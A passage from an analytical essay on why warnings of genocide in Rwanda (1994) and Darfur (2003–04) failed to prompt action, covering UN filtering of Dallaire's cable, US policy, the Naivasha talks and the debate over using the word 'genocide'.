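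The Secretariat's progress report of 30 March described the worsening security but left out a request in Booh-Booh's draft for 48 more military observers. The Secretariat first alluded to the cable in a report to the Council on 31 May, nearly eight weeks into the genocide.

### Inside the US government

*The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2004) uses declassified documents to trace the path of American warnings, which started at a very small embassy in Rwanda. The embassy had no political officer, CIA representative or defence attaché of its own, so Washington relied mainly on Ambassador David Rawson and his deputy, Joyce Leader. At the State Department, one desk officer, Kevin Aiston, covered both Rwanda and Burundi. His superiors, in ascending order, were Arlene Render, the director for Central Africa; Prudence Bushnell, a deputy assistant secretary; and George Moose,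 the assistant secretary for Africa. Moose's reports went through an under secretary to Secretary of State Warren Christopher.

Warnings of renewed war reached officials well up this hierarchy before April. In October 1993 an intelligence estimate rated the chances of renewed conflict in Rwanda as high. The embassy cabled in February that soldiers facing demobilisation might mutiny or attempt a coup. Bushnell and Render visited Kigali in late March and raised the arms caches with Habyarimana in person. On 1 April Rawson wrote to Moose that he feared the recent calm in the capital would not last.

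The informant's claims are harder to trace. Dobbs's collection includes State Department cables about him, so at least part of his account reached some officials in Washington. But John Shattuck, then the assistant secretary for human rights, told a 2014 conference of former officials that he had never known of Dallaire's fax and wasn't sure the Africa bureau had either. He thought the fax would have given "ammunition" to officials who were resisting new limits on UN peacekeeping. Dallaire, who was also there, interrupted to say that President Clinton "did not want to know". Lynch, who reported the exchange, also quotes Bushnell as saying that she was "way down the totem pole" even though she was responsible for Rwanda.

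Bushnell's remark describes the problem of sending a warning to an office without power. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinated foreign policy, had two officials for Africa and nine for Europe and the former Soviet Union. A separate directorate handled peacekeeping under Richard Clarke, with Susan Rice as his deputy on Rwanda. White House papers cited in *Genocide Under Our Watch* (Lynch 2015) place Clarke and Rice at the forefront of American efforts to limit the UN operation, UNAMIR. The article adds that they seem to have had more influence on Rwanda policy than the White House's Africa staff. A warning could therefore reach all of Washington's Africa specialists and still have little effect on what happened to UNAMIR.

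Once the killing began, information reached senior officials quickly. On 6 April Bushnell warned Christopher in a memo that widespread violence was likely. A Pentagon paper of 11 April, published in *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001), predicted "hundreds of thousands of deaths" if the peace process failed. It was apparently written to brief Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, for a dinner with Henry Kissinger.

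On 12 April State Department analysts warned that a sudden withdrawal of UNAMIR could lead to a bloodbath among the civilians it was protecting. Three days later the department instructed its diplomats at the UN to seek such a withdrawal. By 23 April the CIA was using the word "genocide" in a daily bulletin for several hundred policymakers.

CIA officers also briefed Clinton every morning. The agency refused to release his written briefs from those weeks, so we can only infer what he read about Rwanda, though the inference is fairly safe. Ferroggiaro concludes that lack of knowledge was not why the administration stayed out. That is convincing for the weeks after 6 April, but Shattuck's account suggests that filtering had mattered in January, when a stronger mission might have been easier to argue for.

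### Barnett's explanation and a simpler one

The political scientist Michael Barnett worked on peacekeeping at the US mission to the UN in 1993 and 1994. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argues that decent, well-informed people at the UN did so little because many of them had come to see inaction as the right thing to do. He admits that he shared this view at the time.

Peacekeepers were supposed to have the consent of both sides, stay impartial and use force only in self-defence, so they belonged only where there was a peace to keep. In Somalia the UN had gone further and tried to impose order. Pakistani and American soldiers died there in 1993, and governments blamed the UN for the failure. On Barnett's account, UN staff concluded that another such disaster could destroy peacekeeping, along with any good it might do elsewhere. They came to see protecting the organisation as a moral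 duty, and a general in Rwanda who wanted to raid an arms cache as a danger to it. Barnett does not think this excuses them, and he especially criticises the Secretariat for what it failed to tell the Security Council in April 1994.

A simpler reading is that UN officials knew what member states would refuse and saw no point in asking. Plenty of evidence supports this. When the Council set up UNAMIR, it deliberately weakened the mission's role in recovering weapons, partly at American insistence. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes "daily pressure" on the peacekeeping department from the United States and other permanent members to avoid a second Somalia. When the Council finally authorised 5,500 troops in May, hardly any government offered them, which bore out the officials' pessimism.

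The two readings predict different behaviour on steps that needed no Council vote. Officials who wanted to act, and were held back only by the Council, could still have briefed Boutros-Ghali, pressed Habyarimana every week for his promised report, and told the Council that the mandate was too weak. The inquiry accepted the department's view that the raid lay outside the mandate but found the lack of follow-up "incomprehensible". On 9 April, before Belgium had decided to withdraw, the department was already telling UNAMIR in Kigali that it might have to leave. Barnett's argument would predict this record, although overwork and fear of blame could have produced much the same one.

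Member states' views also depended partly on what the UN told them, though the simpler reading treats those views as fixed. A speaker at the 2014 conference, whose transcript the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum holds, said that a letter from Boutros-Ghali had been "extremely influential" in shaping Washington's instructions of 15 April to seek full withdrawal. Those instructions lasted less than a day. The British and Nigerian ambassadors told the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, that the UN could not simply leave, and she rang Clarke to have the instructions changed. The episode shows that asking could sometimes help, but not that the Council would have backed a strong force, since the result was still only a token force of 270.

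The expectation that requests would be refused probably explains the size of the force and the narrow reading of its mandate. Barnett's argument is more useful for explaining why the officials neglected measures that needed few resources and that nobody had forbidden.

### Selection and suppression

Some filtering is unavoidable. In late 1993 the peacekeeping department managed about 70,000 peacekeepers worldwide. Annan received daily and weekly situation reports from Rwanda alone, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. If his staff had forwarded everything to Boutros-Ghali, they would have buried the important messages among the routine ones.

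Information overload is a poor excuse for how officials handled the January cable, however. The reference entry *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters* records that Annan and Riza first said they did not remember it, and later said they had received too much information to realise its significance. But the department replied twice in about a day, and the inquiry took the caution of those replies as proof that both men had understood how serious the cable was.

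The officials had defensible reasons for caution. The informant might have been lying, and his life was at risk. Rwanda had also joined the Security Council that month, so anything said there would reach Habyarimana's government, and Secretariat staff told the inquiry that this limited what they felt able to share. Yet the department had itself ordered Dallaire to give Habyarimana the substance of the militia allegations, so after 12 January secrecy could justify withholding the informant's identity from the Council, but not the allegations.

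A good test for whether to pass a warning up is whether it bears on a decision the recipient is about to make. On 14 January, Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana by telephone that the UN would have to withdraw unless the peace process moved forward. He repeated the threat to the president's envoy on 1 March. The inquiry pointed out that this threat may have encouraged the extremists to obstruct the peace process, since they reportedly wanted the Belgians gone. Boutros-Ghali needed to know what the informant had said about the extremists' aims, even if the informant had only a modest chance of being right.

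Officials who doubt a source should usually still pass the warning on, along with their doubts. The department could have refused the raid and still told the Council, in one sentence, that an informant of uncertain reliability had described a plan to kill Belgian troops and perhaps exterminate Tutsi in Kigali.

Senior officials also need enough detail to know what to ask about. In a December report, Boutros-Ghali briefly mentioned a "reportedly ruthless" armed group in northern Rwanda. The American delegation asked about it in the Council on 5 January, and by the next day Dallaire had given headquarters a full account of the November massacre of 55 people, whose killers he believed were well organised. Council members had never heard of the informant, so they could not ask a similar question about him.

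### Remedies

One remedy is to pass warnings through fewer people. In 1994 Boutros-Ghali's personal envoy, Chinmaya Gharekhan, briefed the Council, often from notes prepared by other departments, and the officials who followed Rwanda every day were not normally in the room. By 1999 the UN had largely changed this practice, and the inquiry also wanted special representatives and the human rights chief to speak to the Council directly. Direct access removes some chances to soften a message, but it still depends on what the person in the field believes. Dallaire might not have warned the Council about ethnic killing in early March, because he was discounting it himself.

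Recording dissent would help reduce self-censorship. If the Secretariat had been required to print the field's original estimate beside its own proposal, the Council would have seen both 4,500 and 2,548, and its members would have had to choose the smaller number openly. The inquiry similarly recommended that proposals reflect a mission's real needs instead of "a previously perceived consensus".

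The State Department has had a formal dissent channel since 1971, which lets diplomats send objections past their immediate superiors. In April of that year, the American consul general in Dacca, Archer Blood, and his staff sent a formal dissent protesting Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's massacres in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. A record of dissent makes it harder for leaders to claim later that nobody told them, but it doesn't oblige them to listen, and it can harm the person who signs it.

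A duty to brief is the most promising of the three for a case like the January cable. The UN could require staff to report any allegation of a plan to exterminate a group, or to kill peacekeepers, to the secretary-general and the whole Council within a few days, along with their doubts about it. Officials would no longer have to decide whether the news was welcome, and they would have some protection if the allegation proved false. That protection matters because, as a former American intelligence official argues in The Cipher Brief, the person who acts on a false alarm faces visible consequences, while the blame for inaction is spread across the institution.

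The categories would have to be narrow, or the Council would get more alarms than it could read. Staff could also satisfy the rule with a vague line in a long report. Even a clear duty needs someone to enforce it. In 1999 the inquiry called for a better flow of information to the Council, but in 2009 UN officials withheld casualty figures during the last months of the war in Sri Lanka.

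## Competing diplomatic priorities: Darfur in 2003 and 2004

Mukesh Kapila, the UN's most senior official in Sudan, took his warnings about Darfur, in the west of the country, to Washington, London and Oslo in person but got little response. It is therefore hard to blame filtering for the slow response to Darfur.

Critics often attribute the gap between warning and response to a lack of attention. That can mean officials did not know about the killing, knew but were too busy with other crises, or knew and had time but put another goal first. More staff can relieve overload, but they make no difference when officials have chosen another priority.

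### The war and the warnings

Two rebel groups, the Sudan Liberation Army and the Justice and Equality Movement, took up arms in Darfur in early 2003 over the Khartoum government's neglect of the region. In April they raided the airfield at El Fasher. *Unwilling and Unable* (Traub, 2010) reports that they destroyed helicopters and bombers and killed 75 soldiers. The government did not trust its army to fight back, because many soldiers came from Darfur's non-Arab peoples, so it turned to the Janjaweed, a militia drawn mainly from Arab tribes. The militia's successors captured El Fasher in 2025.

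Gifkins's *Darfur* describes the usual form of attack. Aircraft bombed a village, and then the Janjaweed arrived, sometimes with soldiers, to kill, rape and loot. They dropped corpses into wells and smashed cooking utensils so that nobody could live there again.

Amnesty International warned about Darfur in February 2003 and called for an international inquiry two months later. In mid-September Kapila sent UN headquarters a report that named senior figures in Khartoum as directing the militias. In October he toured Western capitals to ask governments to put Darfur on the Security Council's agenda, but none supported him. Khartoum kept almost all aid agencies out of the region from late October until late February 2004. In early December Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the press that Darfur had become one of the world's worst humanitarian crises.

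On 19 March 2004 Kapila told the BBC that the violence was an organised attempt to do away with a group of people. He told reporters that the only difference between Darfur and Rwanda was the numbers involved. He knew his superiors would see the interview as insubordination, and he soon had to leave Sudan.

Two weeks later Egeland finally briefed the Council and spoke of "ethnic cleansing". China, Pakistan and Algeria insisted on softer language, so the Council merely asked the parties to co-operate. The government and the rebels signed a ceasefire on 8 April, and reports of violations followed almost at once. The Council adopted its first resolution on Darfur in late July. International Crisis Group's *Why nobody is doing enough for Darfur* criticised the resolution for only hinting at sanctions and sending no troops to protect civilians. The United States called the violence genocide that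 September.

Nobody knows how many people died in Darfur. Traub cites UN sources that estimate at least 300,000 deaths, while Grant (2009) reports estimates from 200,000 to 450,000. In 2005 the British government gave a range of 70,000 to 300,000 or more. The totals differ partly because some surveys left out most of the violence. A World Health Organization estimate covered only March to mid-October 2004 and counted violent deaths only in the camps.

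### The talks in Naivasha

The competing goal was to end Sudan's other war, which the government had been fighting since 1983 against southern rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A). That war killed about two million people and drove 4.5 million from their homes. The two sides agreed a truce in October 2002 and then negotiated a permanent settlement, mainly in the Kenyan town of Naivasha, with the backing of the United States, Britain and Norway, known as the "troika".

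The troika had worked on these talks for years. Conservative Christians in the United States also cared about the south, where many people were Christian. Traub adds that the Bush administration seems to have wanted a deal in time to bring President Omar al-Bashir and the southern leader, John Garang, to Washington in late January 2004.

The table compares the progress of the talks with the growing number of people who had fled their homes in Darfur. The displacement figures come from the UN mission in Sudan, as Traub reports; the American embassy's cable *Scorched Earth in Darfur and the Policy Response* (U.S. Department of State, 2004); International Crisis Group's *Darfur Rising* (2004); a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament; and Cohen's *The international response to Darfur* (2005).

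| Date | People uprooted in Darfur | North-south talks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | 600,000 | The parties miss their own end-of-year deadline |
| February 2004 | 500,000–700,000, plus 100,000 in Chad | Wealth-sharing settled in January; talks resume after a three-week break |
| March 2004 | 830,000 | Deadlock over three disputed areas |
| May–June 2004 | Over 1 million, plus 130,000 in Chad | Framework protocols signed on 26 May |
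| 2005 | 2.4 million, plus 200,000 in Chad | Final agreement signed on 9 January |

### Ignorance, overload or priority

Ignorance is a fair explanation for the first few months. Gifkins finds that the UN and the aid agencies genuinely lacked information, particularly until mid-2003. UNICEF had staff in Darfur, but its headquarters says it did not grasp the full scale of the crisis until late that year. Kapila admits that he didn't see the full danger that summer either.

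This explanation is much weaker from the autumn of 2003 onward. Kapila told PBS, the American broadcaster, that he had realised the powerful governments "were actually quite aware of what was happening". On 22 January 2004 the American embassy in Khartoum reminded Washington, in a cable titled *Next Steps on Darfur*, that it had been reporting extensively on Darfur for months (U.S. Department of State, 2004). In mid-February American officials flew over a string of settlements that were still burning.

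Kieran Prendergast, who ran the UN's political department, told the makers of a PBS documentary that he had never seen the memos from Kapila and Egeland. FRONTLINE's *Mukesh Kapila's Memo to the United Nations* (2007) reproduces two of Kapila's memos, from December 2003 and March 2004, with Prendergast among the addressees, though that doesn't prove he read them. He also told Traub that he had taken the violence for an "extremely vicious pacification campaign", of a kind Khartoum had waged before, and had thought it more productive to talk to the government privately. This sounds more like disagreement with Kapila than ignorance of what was happening.

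Western governments were also overloaded, as they were occupied with Iraq and Afghanistan. Clare Short, Britain's development secretary until May 2003, wrote in *Darfur is the proof we are failing Africa* (2006) that the United States and Britain were "distracted and weakened by events in Iraq". However, she was explaining why they would not back a UN force with the power to impose peace, which would have required troops and money. A stern message to Khartoum required neither, and these governments did have time for Sudan, since their diplomats were regularly meeting its ministers about the south.

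The Iraq war did more damage by making American leadership unwelcome. By April 2004 Washington was pressing for a strong resolution on Darfur at the UN Commission on Human Rights, but Traub thinks bitterness over the invasion made it hard for other Western states to follow and gave developing countries a pretext to resist.

Counter-terrorism is harder to assess. Sudan had sheltered Osama bin Laden in the 1990s, but its intelligence service helped the CIA after the attacks of September 2001, and Washington risked losing that help if it quarrelled with Khartoum. Khartoum also wanted good relations with President Bush, however, which gave Washington some leverage. In three embassy cables from January and February 2004, American diplomats discuss the peace talks at length and never mention intelligence-sharing, although censors removed passages from two of the cables.

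The evidence that the troika put the talks first is much stronger. Egeland recalls that he offered to brief every Council president, and that the Americans and British told him, "We're not going to have this on the Security Council agenda." Norway took the same view. Putting an item on the agenda takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no member can veto it, so this was one of the easiest steps available. Richard Williamson, an American diplomat, says colleagues who wanted to speak out were told to temper their words "because the bird was almost in the hand". In February 2005 Kapila told a British parliamentary committee that the UK government had suggested he ease his criticism until the talks ended (Reeves, 2005, *"We have learned nothing from Rwanda"*).

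These are recollections, but documents from the time are consistent with them. In the January cable the embassy recommended "continued clear separation" between the north-south talks and any peace process for Darfur. In *The Darfur Rebels Call* (U.S. Department of State, 2004), Gerard Gallucci, the head of the embassy, reports that a rebel spokesman telephoned him on 28 February, in the middle of a battle, and suggested that his movement join the talks in Kenya. Gallucci replied that the talks were at a difficult stage and another issue would not help, but that whatever the two sides agreed would become the model for all of Sudan.

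The British government denied ranking the two conflicts. In its reply to the committee, DFID (2005), Britain's development ministry, said the government had worked on both in parallel, but conceded that it should have done more earlier. It pointed out that Short had raised access for aid agencies with Sudan's vice-president as early as April 2003, and that her successor but one, Hilary Benn, had pressed the Sudanese government in person that December. The Americans also pressed the Sudanese government, telling its ministers in February 2004 to admit aid agencies, control the Janjaweed, negotiate a ceasefire and accept monitors.

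Until the spring of 2004, the troika's members mostly raised Darfur in private, with no penalty attached, and kept it away from the Security Council and the talks. This suggests that they took the problem seriously but ranked it second.

### The case for waiting

The diplomats' reasoning had three premises:

1. The Naivasha talks could end a larger war.
2. Pressing Khartoum over Darfur would wreck them.
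3. Darfur could wait until the parties had signed.

The first premise was sound. The Comprehensive Peace Agreement, signed in January 2005, lasted until the south voted for independence in 2011, although Khartoum obstructed parts of it. The agreement still had value even though South Sudan's own civil war began in 2013. But the British committee usefully distinguished between losing the deal and delaying it. The north and south had already largely stopped fighting, so in its view a delay of a few months would have done little practical harm.

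Later events make the second premise look doubtful. In April 2004 Kofi Annan, by then UN secretary-general, raised the possibility of military action, and Bush publicly condemned "atrocities" in Sudan. On 25 May the Security Council issued a formal statement on Darfur. The next day Khartoum and the SPLM/A signed the protocols that settled their main outstanding questions. The talks also continued after the July resolution and the American genocide finding.

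This doesn't show that the talks would have survived harder pressure in December 2003, when Khartoum was in the middle of its campaign and had more to lose by stopping. Traub accepts that Khartoum might have abandoned the peace agreement. The committee was too confident when it wrote that there was "no doubt" events would have turned out differently if governments had not sidelined Darfur.

The troika's restraint may also have slowed the north-south agreement it was meant to protect. If the talks shielded Khartoum from pressure, Khartoum had a reason to prolong them. In PBS's *FRONTLINE Investigates Why the International Community Failed to Stop the Genocide*, Kapila recalls friendly contacts in the Sudanese government telling him that they were delaying the agreement to finish in Darfur first. His contacts are anonymous, but the International Crisis Group had judged in March 2004 that Khartoum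 was counting on foreign attention staying on the talks.

The third premise was wrong and did the most harm. Gifkins cites research by Julie Flint and Alex de Waal which found that the great majority of the killings took place in the year before April 2004. The diplomats had expected a short wait. According to *Africa Press Guidance* (U.S. Department of State, 2003), the two sides had promised the American secretary of state a final agreement by the end of 2003. On 12 May 2004 Benn was still telling Parliament that the talks "seem to be reaching their final stages" (Hansard), but the final signing was eight months away.

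Gallucci's promise of a model for all of Sudan also went largely unfulfilled. Only one rebel faction signed the Darfur Peace Agreement of 2006, and the war continued. Short suggests that the talks between Khartoum and the south helped cause the rebellion, because groups left out of the bargain concluded that they had to fight for recognition.

How much harm the delay did depends on what earlier pressure could have achieved. Kapila thinks the best chance to restrain Khartoum came between July and December 2003, when the economy was weak, the government was unsure of itself and even talk of sanctions might have worried it. This is plausible but untested, and Khartoum's attacks continued after the Security Council took up Darfur in 2004.

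The case is stronger for humanitarian access. Khartoum lifted some restrictions on aid groups in February 2004, days after the Americans complained, and eased its permit rules in May under further pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Too Little, Too Late* (2004) notes that access began to improve only in March and that officials kept obstructing aid workers. By April, displacement was causing more deaths than violence, largely through hunger and disease, so getting aid in a few months earlier would probably have saved many lives even if the Janjaweed had continued their attacks.

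### When waiting is a defensible choice

A government that cannot pursue two goals at once has to put one first, and sometimes that means delaying its response to a warning. The delay is defensible if officials have good reason to think the goals conflict, admit the harm it may cause, and set a date to review the decision. In the meantime, they should still take any steps that don't endanger the goal they put first.

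In October 2003 the troika could have met these conditions. The north-south deal seemed weeks away, a truce signed in Darfur in September was nominally in force, and the scale of the violence was uncertain. By January the truce had collapsed, the deadline for the deal had passed and the UN had counted 600,000 displaced people. Some American officials changed their minds, writing in the cable of 17 February that a "piecemeal response" would not contain the crisis. Yet the Council did not hear from Egeland for another six weeks.

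Officials can avoid choosing between the two goals by setting a warning aside and denying that they are giving anything up. Ministers who believe they are pursuing both in parallel never have to decide how many burned villages would justify risking the talks. Asking Kapila to tone down his criticism was worse, because it also made it harder for other governments and the public to weigh the goals themselves.

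The committee asked the British government what it had learned about putting one peace process before another. The government replied in June 2005 that it had not yet formally reviewed the question, but agreed that it should consider doing so.

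## Calling violence genocide, civil war or ancient hatred

The United States called the violence in Darfur genocide in September 2004, but its officials had avoided using that word about Rwanda for much of the spring of 1994. Many accounts of the Rwandan genocide treat that avoidance as a cause of inaction. Other writers blame frames, which are shared descriptions of a conflict that imply its cause and the fitting response. Diplomats who see a civil war look for a ceasefire, and diplomats who see an ancient hatred may conclude that outsiders can do nothing. Both arguments are hard to establish because leaders may decide to stay out first and then choose a description of the violence that fits their decision.

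### Avoiding the word in 1994

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. American intelligence analysts were applying the word to Rwanda by 23 April 1994. On 28 April, a reporter asked Christine Shelly, a State Department spokeswoman, whether she could apply it. In footage from the PBS documentary *The Triumph of Evil*, she replies that the term has "a very precise legal meaning" and that the department needs to know more of the facts.

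On 1 May a Pentagon official wrote a discussion paper on points likely to come up at the next meeting between departments. *What's in a Word?* (Adams, 2020) quotes the official's advice on one of them, a proposal for an international investigation into possible violations of the Convention: "Be careful." The State Department's lawyers had worried the day before that a finding of genocide could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". Officials were therefore nervous even about an investigation that might lead to such a finding.

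The table compares what officials wrote privately with what they said in public. It draws on the declassified papers that Ferroggiaro and PBS published and on Samantha Power's article in The Atlantic Monthly (2001).

| Date in 1994 | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 23–28 April | A CIA bulletin and a State Department briefing use "genocide" | Shelly says the department needs more facts |
| 1 May | The Pentagon paper advises caution about a finding | No change |
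| 16–18 May | State Department lawyers and intelligence analysts conclude that the killing fits the Convention's definition; officials seek approval to say "genocide has occurred" | No change |
| 21 May | Secretary of State Christopher approves "acts of genocide have occurred" for general use, and "genocide has occurred" only for a UN human rights resolution | No change |
| 25–26 May | A White House lawyer advises that a finding creates no legal duty to act | The administration speaks of "acts of genocide" |
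| 10 June | Shelly still has guidance on which phrases to use | Shelly repeats "acts of genocide"; Christopher, in Istanbul, accepts "genocide" |

The administration had already used the phrase "acts of genocide" about Bosnia. A paper printed that February in the Congressional Record (1994) lists statements containing that phrase, "borders on genocide" and "tantamount to genocide", and argues that none of them amounted to a clear finding. The officials who drafted Christopher's guidance on Rwanda wanted its wording to be consistent with the wording used on Bosnia.

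The phrase "acts of genocide" makes little legal sense as a lesser charge. Anyone who commits one of the acts listed in the Convention with the necessary intent has committed genocide. On 10 June Alan Elsner of Reuters asked Shelly how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, and she answered that she was not in a position to say. She had a fair point that not every killing in Rwanda qualified, since the militias also murdered Hutu for their politics, but the Convention doesn't require every killing in a country to qualify.

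The hedged wording had some effect. On 25 May the UN Human Rights Commission agreed to appoint a special rapporteur for Rwanda and send human rights officers there. In *UN Human Rights Commission*, written the next day, Shattuck and Bennet (1994) told Christopher that this was a major victory for American human rights policy, partly because the resolution included the American view that acts of genocide might have occurred. By then State Department analysts were reporting estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 dead.

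The United States also tried to influence what other governments said. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador on the Security Council, told PBS that his superiors, at American request, had suggested he stop calling the killing genocide. The Council debated the word at the end of April, and the non-aligned members sided with Rwanda, according to a list of cables published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The statement the Council adopted on 30 April used the Genocide Convention's language to describe the crime but left out the word "genocide".

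### Whether the word created a duty to intervene

The usual explanation for this caution depends on three claims:

1. The Convention obliges governments to prevent genocide.
2. A government takes on that obligation when it uses the word.
3. To meet the obligation, the United States would have had to intervene in Rwanda.

Article I of the Genocide Convention creates a duty to prevent genocide, which the parties "undertake to prevent and to punish" in peace or in war. But the text gives almost no guidance on how to prevent it. Article VIII only allows a party to ask UN bodies to take whatever action they consider appropriate. In 1994 no international court had ruled on what the duty to prevent required.

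On 26 February 2007, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide when they killed more than 7,000 Muslim men around the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia had sued Serbia over the war of 1992–95, and *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes the case as the first such case between two countries. The court did not hold Serbia responsible for the killing itself, but found that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent it (ICJ, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2007).

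Under the 2007 ruling, a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, whether or not it calls the violence genocide. By this standard the United States had a duty to act by 23 April at the latest, and probably from the first days of the killing.

The Srebrenica findings show why the threshold for preventive action has to be the risk of genocide. In the ICJ's summary of the judgment, the judges date the killers' genocidal intent to about 12 or 13 July 1995, after the town had fallen. A government that waited for proof of intent would have had almost no time to prevent the killings.

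The claim that the duty would have required intervention is also mostly wrong. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that the duty concerns conduct, not results. A state must take the measures reasonably available to it, and breaches the duty only if it manifestly fails to. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which is affected by factors such as distance and political ties. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the Bosnian Serb army because it had financed and supplied it. The Court expected Serbia to use that influence, not to send troops against its own allies. The judges still awarded Bosnia no compensation, because they could not establish that Serbian pressure would have prevented the massacre.

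The United States had much less influence over Rwanda's militias than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serbs, but it had considerable influence at the UN. If the 2007 standard had applied in 1994, American lawyers could probably have defended a refusal to send American soldiers, but would have found it harder to defend the instructions of 15 April to seek the withdrawal of all UN peacekeepers.

The United States faced little risk of a lawsuit in any case, because it had joined the Genocide Convention on condition that nobody could sue it at the International Court of Justice without its consent. Joan Donoghue, a State Department lawyer who later became president of the court, pointed this out in *Mechanisms for Holding Individuals Accountable for Events in Rwanda* (1994), her June review of the options for prosecuting the killers.

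By late May 1994, American officials' own lawyers had told them much the same as the court ruled in 2007. The memo behind Christopher's guidance of 21 May found that neither "genocide" nor "acts of genocide" created a legal obligation. Five days later Alan Kreczko, a White House lawyer, sent an email, since released by the Clinton Library, to Steinberg, the National Security Council's senior official for Africa. Kreczko wrote that a finding of genocide would create no legal duty to take particular action, but would increase "political pressure to do something about it". He knew that human rights groups disagreed and considered a state that failed to act an accomplice.

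Fear of a legal duty may therefore explain the caution of late April and early May, but not why Shelly was still evading reporters' questions on 10 June. That day The New York Times, quoted in Kwibuka's *10 June 1994*, reported that the administration had told its spokesmen to avoid the word "genocide" to limit moral pressure to stop the killing. Power also describes a call in late April on which Susan Rice asked how the congressional elections might go if the administration said "genocide" and did nothing. Rice does not remember the remark, but told The Atlantic Monthly that it would have been completely inappropriate. Tony Marley, a State Department military adviser who heard the call, described the question to PBS without saying who asked it.

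A more respectable worry was that the United States would lose credibility if it called the violence genocide and then did nothing. But this is a reason to stay silent only if a government has already decided to do nothing.

### What followed the findings of 2004 and 2025

Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee on 9 September 2004 that genocide had taken place in Darfur and might still be going on. The Pulitzer Center notes that the executive branch had never used the word for a continuing conflict. State Department investigators had interviewed more than 1,100 refugees in Chad. They had good evidence of mass killing, but it was less clear whether Khartoum intended to destroy a group. Powell's legal adviser said of the evidence, "we can justify it one way, or we can justify it the other".

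Powell also told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination", and the United States sent no combat troops. He cited Article VIII and asked the UN to investigate, and later that month the Security Council set up a commission of inquiry. The commission reported in January 2005 that Sudan's government had no policy of genocide, but that government forces and militias had committed crimes against humanity and war crimes. In March the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. The ICC charged President Bashir with genocide in 2010, but Sudan has never handed him over.

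Adams thinks Powell miscalculated in hoping that the word "genocide" would push the Council into stopping the atrocities. Diplomats were especially sceptical of Powell's evidence because he had presented the case about Iraq's weapons to the Council the year before. His finding did help to bring about the inquiry. The Council's own commission later rejected the word, but the Council still took its strongest step, the referral, for which crimes against humanity were sufficient grounds.

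The United States made the second finding on 7 January 2025, when it determined that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed, and its allies had committed genocide in Darfur. On the same day it imposed sanctions on the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, and on seven companies in the United Arab Emirates linked to the force. The Biden administration had thirteen days left in office. It had already accused the RSF of crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing in December 2023, so it could have imposed the same sanctions a year earlier without a genocide finding.

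Despite the sanctions, the RSF captured El Fasher that October and killed more than 6,000 people there in three days, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). In an opinion piece, *America called it genocide. The ICC shelved the warrant*, MacCammon (2026) complains that the ICC's prosecutors have not sought any new arrest warrants over the RSF's campaign. The lack of new warrants is weak evidence about the American finding, because the prosecutors make their own decisions and the United States is not a member of the court.

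The two findings show that using the word "genocide" does not compel a government to intervene, but they are weaker evidence of what the word might have done in April 1994. Officials then had no precedent to reassure them that they could say it and carry on as before. About 2,100 peacekeepers were still in Rwanda after the Belgians left on 19 April, and the Council did not vote to cut the force until two days later. A public finding of genocide that week might have helped, even without bringing in new soldiers, by embarrassing some governments into leaving the existing ones in place.

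Governments cannot wait for a court to settle the question either. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that the ICJ condemned a state for genocide for the first time on 19 November 2026, nine years after the Myanmar army drove most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Mass atrocities may also never meet the legal test for genocide. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found overwhelming evidence of massive killings across the country but was convinced of genocidal intent only at Srebrenica.

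### "Civil war" and the search for a ceasefire

The description of the violence in Rwanda as civil war was partly true, because the RPF went back to war as soon as the massacres began. When Joyce Leader returned from the Kigali embassy, she told her State Department colleagues that three kinds of killing were under way: war, political murder and genocide. A ceasefire could end only the war between the two armies.

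For weeks, however, diplomats mainly sought a ceasefire. When the Security Council cut UNAMIR on 21 April, it told the remaining troops to mediate between the two sides and try to obtain one. Four days later, in *USG Actions on Rwanda*, Steinberg (1994) responded to press stories that the administration was failing to act. He told colleagues that America's capacity to end the killing was "painfully limited", but credited the administration with asking regional leaders to bring the army and the RPF together to agree a ceasefire and return to the Arusha process.

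Most victims were dying at roadblocks, in churches and in their homes, often far from the front. The killers could continue without a war, so a ceasefire might not have slowed them. But it would have stopped the RPF, whose advance was ending the massacres district by district. The organisers of the genocide therefore had good reason to want a ceasefire. Prudence Bushnell telephoned Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, the defence ministry official who coordinated the killing, and told him to stop it. He too called for a ceasefire. Ferroggiaro notes the irony that Bagosora and the Americans were asking for the same thing for very different reasons.

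The civil-war frame also affected the argument about sending more troops. Peacekeeping by consent comes under Chapter VI of the UN Charter and usually has to wait for a ceasefire, while Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise troops to use force. On a conference call around 11 May, State Department and National Security Council officials argued for a mission that would not have to wait for a ceasefire. The Pentagon firmly opposed the plan, which its note-taker described as a Chapter VII operation in "Chapter VI sheep's clothing".

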